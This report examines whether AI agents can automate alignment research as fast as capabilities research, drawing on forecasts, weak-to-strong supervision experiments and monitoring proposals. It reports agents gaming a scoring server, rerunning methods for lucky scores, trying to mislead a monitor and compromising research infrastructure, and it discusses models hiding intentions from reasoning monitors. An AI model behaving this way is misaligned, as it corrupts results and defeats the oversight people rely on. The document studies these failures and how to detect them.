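In most fields, researchers can get by with some bad judgment because later work exposes it. Physicists, for example, gave up the ether after experiments went against it and a better theory appeared. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, Griffin (2026) argues that alignment research may lack a safe way to make such corrections.

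Feedback can be more or less direct, and direct feedback is often more dangerous. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works, but it could kill them. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people. Griffin thinks capabilities researchers have better options between these extremes. It's hard to say whether an agent has had a good research idea, but the idea eventually leads to a better benchmark score or it doesn't. A company can even judge an agent's business decisions by its profits. That exposes the company to financial and legal risk, but it usually survives to try again. (The resulting AI system could still be dangerous. Griffin's claim is only that getting the feedback needn't be.)

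The most direct test of a method for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be to build one with that method and see whether it caused a catastrophe. If it did, no one could learn from the failure. The safest alternative is to ask human experts whether the research looks good, but this rewards errors they can't see. Griffin considers the existence of useful tests between these two a central open question.

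Companies also gain less from making many attempts when they may be unable to recover from a mistake. In capabilities research, an agent with poor taste can try twenty optimizers and keep the one that works. If it keeps a useless one by mistake, a larger training run will probably reveal the error, and the company will have wasted some money. As Carlsmith puts it, "you pick yourself up; you try again." A company that relies on a flawed safety case may not get a second attempt. An agent that produces twenty alignment methods is therefore much less useful if nobody can identify the good one before deployment.

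Commercial incentives widen the difference. Companies can sell better capabilities directly, so they have a strong reason to build the training environments, tools and datasets that agents need for capabilities research. They also have a reason to fix misbehavior that customers notice, such as false claims of success, and some of that work will help alignment research. The incentive is weakest for flaws that don't show in ordinary use, which are the ones Bowkis and colleagues worry about. Carlsmith expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluating fuzzy work, since many valuable tasks involve it, but fears the solutions could arrive too late, after most of the acceleration in capabilities.

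### A forecast for ten research areas

In a forecast published in January 2026, one forecaster tried to weigh these considerations against one another. The forecast predicted the order in which ten areas of AI research would become ten times as fast, but not the dates. The forecaster rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with 10 most favorable to automation, and averaged those ratings with ones from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving the human ratings more weight.

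| Area | Field | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolds | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and inference | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Producing and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Post-training methods | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 5.93 |
| AI control (limiting the harm a scheming system could do) | Safety | 5.78 |
| Interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model) | Safety | 5.53 |
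| Better pretraining algorithms | Capabilities | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight (using AI to help people evaluate AI) | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

Capabilities areas average 6.45 and safety areas 5.21. The next table breaks down that gap of 1.24 points by factor.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
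| Need for labor rather than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Little risk from scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |

Capabilities research has better feedback than alignment research, but it depends more on compute, which agents can't produce by working faster. The forecaster gave these two factors equal weight, so their effects nearly cancel, and most of the predicted gap comes from smaller factors. Someone who thought compute mattered 50% more than feedback could reasonably expect a much smaller gap. The forecaster spent about a week on the project and asked readers to take the conclusions lightly.

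One critic argued that the forecast underestimates the importance of task length. If agents can reliably do a week's work, testing whether a new agent is better could require even longer tasks. Capabilities researchers would then get slow feedback or have to find a quicker substitute. Much alignment research could continue with tasks that take minutes or hours, such as checking whether a model lies in a short conversation. The critic made exceptions for pretraining, where the loss is already a good measure and quick to compute, and for efficiency work, which leaves the model's abilities unchanged. The critic later said the point belonged under quality of feedback.

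The objection would have to be very strong to reverse the forecast by itself. If capabilities areas scored four points below safety areas on task length, and task length had the same weight as feedback, the gap would shrink to almost nothing. The critic also thought scheming should be treated as something that either happens or doesn't. If scheming is dropped from the calculation, capabilities research still scores about 0.9 points higher.

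Another reader pointed out that some safety work can use large amounts of mediocre output. Researchers in AI control need many examples of an attacker hiding a flaw in a program, and even clumsy attacks are useful. A thousand mediocre ideas for pretraining would be much less useful, because testing them takes so much compute. The forecaster agreed that this factor would favor some safety areas, but hadn't included it in the scores.

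### How different are the two fields?

Most published alignment research looks a lot like other empirical science. For example, researchers train a model on insecure code and find that it also becomes malicious in unrelated conversations, or they trace which internal signals lead a model to a false explanation. Unlike most biologists or neuroscientists, they can both repeat such experiments at computer speed and look inside the system. Carlsmith adds that these experiments often need much less compute than capabilities research. This part of alignment research could even be automated before capabilities research.

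AI agents were already doing a large share of alignment research by the end of 2025. *Alignment is not solved*, a post by Jan Leike of Anthropic, reports that Claude was writing almost all of the research code and reading most of the transcripts that researchers used to read, and could run standard evaluations mostly on its own. Leike expects an automated alignment researcher to emerge through many small improvements, which would let safeguards develop alongside it. But he acknowledges that fuzzy tasks such as applying research taste might become the bottleneck.

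Researchers can also find ways to score progress on some fuzzy problems. *takes on automating alignment*, a post from April 2026, argues that agents could do more alignment research by hill climbing than people think, including in AI control and in making models easier to monitor. The post warns that this easily leads to reward hacking, and recommends keeping the validation data out of the agent's reach and setting traps to catch cheating. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, covers ten problems that already had public benchmarks or automated audits, and cautions that its results may not extend to open-ended work that is hard to supervise. Deciding whether a benchmark captures the real problem is also fuzzy.

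Carlsmith is optimistic mainly because empirical research could help with the conceptual part of alignment research. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reach the same results. If a method of supervision works there, it might also work on alignment questions whose answers nobody knows. The step from physics to alignment is the weak point, because a method could succeed in physics by finding the truth or by finding what persuades physicists, and these differ only where the physicists are wrong.

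Capabilities research also needs judgment. The agents in InnovationEval couldn't match SDPO even though they had a score to raise, and people at Anthropic still choose which projects to pursue. *AI Safety Isn’t So Unique* argues that safety research isn't drastically different from research in other fields. To the extent that's true, whatever teaches agents to choose good capabilities projects should also help them choose alignment projects. This mostly answers the claim that alignment takes a special kind of thinking, but it doesn't provide a safe way to test the result.

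People who expect alignment research to lag disagree about what holds it back. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, points to strategic judgment and turning vague concerns into precise questions. AI can suggest a precise version of a question, but Africa thinks a person still has to decide whether it captures the original concern, and considered this unlikely to change within 18 months of March 2026. *Automation collapse* argues that the difficulty is assurance. If people validate AI-written alignment methods by testing them, they will have to do much the same safety work as for methods that people wrote.

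*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, instead attributes the lag to the structure of the field. It argues that progress in alignment depends on building institutional capacity, which better models don't supply automatically. It disputes the assumption that alignment research is limited mainly by how capable the AI is and will speed up as more capable and more dangerous models arrive. Some forecasters have inferred from this assumption that most alignment work will take place in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

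This position gives some reason for optimism, because companies and governments can build institutions now. If intelligence were the obstacle, people could do little except wait for better models, which would also speed up capabilities research. But institutions take time to build, so an organization that waits for the critical period may be unable to use the agents it has. The paper's explanation is compatible with the others, since a well-run institution would still need some way to tell whether an alignment method works.

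### Two ceilings

Even a moderate difference in how much of each field's work can be automated could make one field speed up much more than the other. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of capabilities work and 40 percent of alignment work stay at their old speed. Amdahl's law then limits the overall speedup to a factor of 1/0.1 = 10 for capabilities and 1/0.4 = 2.5 for alignment.

| Speedup of everything else | Capabilities research | Alignment research |
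|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 2.5 |

The gap in automation between capabilities and alignment research is fairly small at first, but it grows as agents improve at the tasks they can already do. So a small gap today wouldn't rule out a large one later.

The result depends most on the two shares, which nobody has measured. The 10 percent share for capabilities may be too low, because large training runs take time however good the agents are. If waiting for compute made up another 30 percent of the work, the ceiling for capabilities would also be 2.5. The calculation also assumes that the slow part of alignment research never speeds up. If better methods of supervision made that part four times as fast, the ceiling for alignment would rise from 2.5 to 10. Doubling the number of qualified reviewers instead would raise it to 5, provided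 they could divide the work among themselves.

A company could also make alignment research appear faster by skipping the slow work of checking it carefully. It would produce more papers and finish its safety assessments sooner, but with more of the errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe. The ceiling of 2.5 applies only if the company keeps checking the work as carefully as before.

Alignment research also does not have to match the speed of capabilities research. According to Griffin, researchers only need to solve alignment for a given level of capability by the time AI reaches that level. Suppose that, at the old speeds, the next model would have taken 20 months of capabilities work and 5 months of alignment work, done in parallel, so that alignment finished 15 months early. With both fields at their maximum speeds, each would take two months. If the alignment work had needed 10 months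 at the old speed, it would now take four, and the company would have to hold the finished model back for two months or release it before the alignment work was done.

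## How has AI-run alignment research gone, and what could stop it falling behind?

In 2026, agents did well on alignment problems for which people had already defined a score. In the fullest test, nine agents studied a small-scale version of a problem people may face later, how to train AI systems that are more capable than people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents far outperformed two human researchers and also found several ways to cheat.

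### A weak teacher and a strong student

Nobody can yet run this experiment with people and superhuman AI, so Wen and colleagues used a small language model in place of the people and a larger one in place of the AI. In this setup, called weak-to-strong supervision, the small model (the teacher) labels training examples, making many mistakes, and the larger model (the student) trains on those labels. The student may have learned a lot about the task in its earlier training, and a good method would draw on that instead of having the student copy the teacher's mistakes.

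The teacher had about 500 million parameters and the student 4 billion. In the main task, they had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the student would reach 80 percent if trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 70 percent with the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23, or 64.6 percent accuracy in this example.

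### Nine agents in five days

The nine agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own sandbox with the existing methods, and they shared findings and code through a forum. The researchers kept the correct labels out of the sandboxes. An agent could send predictions any number of times to a separate server, which returned the PGR. Each training run took less than two hours.

After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. The project cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

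One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the teacher as an unreliable witness. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right 60 percent of the time on examples like this one, while the student's own first impression gives A only a 20 percent chance of being better. By Bayes' rule,

odds that A is better = (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 0.375

which is a probability of about 27 percent, so the student trains on a label that leans toward B. The method has to estimate how reliable the teacher is on each example. It uses clues such as the teacher's confidence and whether the student's impression changes when the prompt is reworded. After training, it repeats the estimate with the student's improved predictions.

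The agents made much faster progress when each began with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the data. Without these directions, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. In earlier trial runs, the agents did worse when given a fixed workflow. Agents without a fixed workflow often ran a small test of an idea before committing to a full training run, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations committed too early. The fast, exact score may explain some of this difference.

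The comparison with people is uneven, because two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time, and they tuned existing methods instead of inventing new ones. Still, the agents' score of 0.97 is far above the people's 0.23, and some of the agents' successful ideas came from directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

### How the agents gamed the score

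Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server. For each of the five examples it was least sure about, one agent changed only that prediction and checked which version had the higher PGR. Other agents trained from many random starting points, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.

Agents found different shortcuts on two further tasks, checking solutions to mathematics problems and checking computer programs. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so an agent could ignore the teacher. In programming, agents ran the code against tests they had written. They also worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models tended to be right.

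Running tests shows nothing about learning from a weak teacher, though it is a good way to check a program. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the researchers detected and disqualified the cheating entries.

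### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The researchers then applied two of the agents' best methods to mathematics and programming, adjusting only their settings. The better one had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, about twice the human result. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher in programming, because it relied on the student's initial predictions, which were much weaker for code.

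A test on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, was less successful, and the 0.5-point improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but according to the full account it was the unreliable-witness method, which had a PGR of only 0.78. So the best-scoring method apparently hasn't been tested at this scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out Sonnet 4's first impressions badly, because they only asked it to answer A or B without reasoning first.

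These transfer tests matter more than the score of 0.97, because calculating a PGR requires correct labels. People training an AI system on questions they couldn't answer would have no such labels, so agents couldn't use PGR to measure their progress. People would have to rely on a method that had worked elsewhere. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that the result doesn't make its models general-purpose alignment scientists.

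### Ten alignment failures

The later study of ten alignment failures, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used a broader set of measures. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models to stop behaviors such as deceiving users, flattering them or obeying jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor and was scored on three to five benchmarks. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of possible improvement achieved on each benchmark, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark scored zero.

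For all ten problems, the top method also improved a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up in conversations with an AI auditor that invented new scenarios. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, the results didn't generalize.

The methods may have made the models less useful in other ways. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general abilities, but their tests could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

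As a baseline, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, which suggests that on problems like these, people contribute more by choosing the benchmarks than by suggesting methods.

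In a trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. The score may overstate the improvement, because the agent was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced it. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

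Agents have done worse when they had to decide what to measure, as in METR's test of designing evaluations and the shadow evaluation on personas. So they seem good at improving a model's score on an alignment benchmark but poor at designing such benchmarks.

### Giving more problems a score

One remedy that follows from these studies is for people to turn alignment questions into reliable benchmarks where they can, so that agents can try hundreds of methods. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't easily exploit.

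That leaves people to write the benchmarks, which is one of the hardest parts, and they can only write them for failures they know about. Some dangerous behavior may be too rare or too mild in today's models for anyone to have measured it. The benchmarks also have to be replaced often as models improve.

Slow feedback is a further problem. In 48 hours, one processor can complete up to 96 half-hour training runs. If a failure appears only after an agent has worked for two days, the same processor can produce it only once in that time. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities.

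### Training models to judge fuzzy work

For questions without a score, Anthropic suggests using weak-to-strong supervision itself. People would be the weak teacher, giving imperfect judgments of, say, how well a model had planned a research project. A good method would then train the model to judge such plans better than the people could.

The method can fail because people and models may share mistakes. In the unreliable-witness example, the student's first impression corrected the teacher. Suppose instead that reply A is worse, but the student has learned the same misconception from human writing and gives A an 80 percent chance of being better. The odds that A is better become (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 6, or a probability of about 86 percent, so the method has increased confidence in the wrong answer.

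### Using AI to check AI

AI can also help people check research that other AI systems produce. In the ten-failure study, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that differed from their descriptions or used forbidden data. This check targets the mismatches between papers and code that are common in other AI-written research.

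A second check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a lucky score, and in eight it had tried to mislead the monitor. None of the 39 became a final reported method. But the monitor may share the agents' blind spots, and nobody knows how many cases it missed. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

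OpenAI relies heavily on another kind of check, reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. The company tries not to reward or penalize this reasoning during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. But Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, warns that this is becoming less reliable. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives three reasons:

- Reasoning increasingly mixes with messages and tool use, which the company does have to supervise.
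- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- They can also do more without writing any reasoning down.

Pachocki hopes to supplement this method with monitors that read a model's internal activity, and expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how much people can trust such monitoring. In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on the essay, Mowshowitz (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra's lack of monitorability alarming.

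People also have to understand what the agents discover. Wen and colleagues verified the agents' methods in far less time than they would have needed to invent them. They expect verification to become harder if developers reward only results, and suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow.

### More compute and staff

Wen and colleagues say they have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. Agents could take over well-specified problems and leave people more time for vague ones. In the ten-failure study, running an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. At that rate, the 112 hours worked by the two people in the weak-to-strong study would have cost $16,800, about as much as the nine agents and their computing combined.

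Extra money is most useful for problems that already have a scoring method, though. On other problems, more agents would mainly produce more work for people to check, so a company would also need more qualified reviewers. The company might also use the time that agents save to do capabilities research rather than alignment research.

Speeding up alignment research alone is harder because money spent on it can also speed up capabilities. Pachocki writes that progress in the two fields has usually been closely connected. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback is an alignment technique that was key to the first AI assistants.

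### OpenAI's plans for pacing

In its September report, OpenAI gives alignment as one reason for automating research, since an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment. It admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it can't assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities. It says that if it finds an unacceptable risk, it will respond appropriately, which could mean slowing or stopping development or deployment.

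OpenAI had recently done this on a small scale. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7 it restricted GPT-6 Astra further, because early evidence suggested the model might have critical cyberattack abilities.

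In the following week, the computing power that researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2 percent. But use for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2 percent. A company can thus restrict its most dangerous model without slowing its overall research much. It could also direct the freed processors to alignment research, but OpenAI doesn't report how much computing power went there.

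Pachocki favors both steering automated research toward alignment and coordinating to slow development when necessary. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He calls for widely required safety standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce, and for voluntary slowdowns until those standards exist.

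It is difficult for one company to slow down alone because its competitors may continue. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly want governments, rivals or other institutions to impose restraint on everyone. Pachocki also gives the counterargument that people may need more capable AI to defend computer systems against dangerous AI, and a company that fell behind would have less to offer. A slowdown would also delay any alignment advance that depends on better models.

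Critics have questioned how far outsiders can rely on OpenAI's account. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set and defined the goal, took the measurements and graded the result. The commitment to slow down has a similar weakness, since OpenAI itself decides when a risk is unacceptable. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, calls the leading companies "lousy messengers" on safety but thinks it would be foolish to ignore them. OpenAI's warnings also go against its commercial interest in appearing safe, which gives them some credibility.

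Governments would need to prepare before they could slow AI development quickly. Import AI (2026), Clark's newsletter, discusses proposals from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, for tracking automated AI research. Clark compares the proposals to fitting a car with pedals and sensors, which would make it easier to slow down or change course in a crisis.

### Which measurements would reveal a lag?

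*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 measurements of how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has. It recommends three for comparing safety research with capabilities research: AI test scores, experiments with human and AI teams, and staff surveys. Others concern oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the research. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets.

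| Measurement | Possible sign of trouble | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Scores rise faster on capabilities tasks than on safety tasks | Most tests cover software engineering |
| Experiments comparing people, AI and mixed teams | AI helps much more with capabilities tasks | They are expensive, and results depend on the people and tasks |
| Staff surveys | Pretraining teams report larger speedups than safety teams | People may misjudge their own productivity |
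| How researchers spend their time | Time spent checking falls while AI produces more | Hours don't show how careful the checking is |
| Defects found later in AI's work | More serious defects get past review | Some defects may never come to light |

A survey of speed could be misleading without a measure of defects, since a safety team can work faster by checking less. Chan and colleagues recommend using several measurements together. They also propose counting how often AI systems try to sabotage research or hide misbehavior, and listing which actions AI may take without human approval.

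Companies publish some of this information, but their headline figures don't compare alignment with capabilities research. OpenAI's November report has sections on agent use and its cost relative to labor, researchers' time and opinions, code, experiments and general capabilities, but none specifically about alignment research. The 26 percent of research and development that Claude reportedly led at Anthropic in August also covers all of the company's work. Staff surveys would be a fairly easy place to start, since both companies already run them and could report results for safety and capabilities teams separately. OpenAI supports a legal requirement for companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, but this would reveal a lag in alignment only if companies had to report separate figures for the two fields.

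Even good measurements might come too late, because many cover only automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues warn that automating one last human task could greatly speed up research while barely changing the measurements. Outsiders would also need a way to verify them, because a company that feared regulation might understate how much it had automated. And if the measurements suggested that AI was speeding up safety research more than capabilities research, companies might take more risks.
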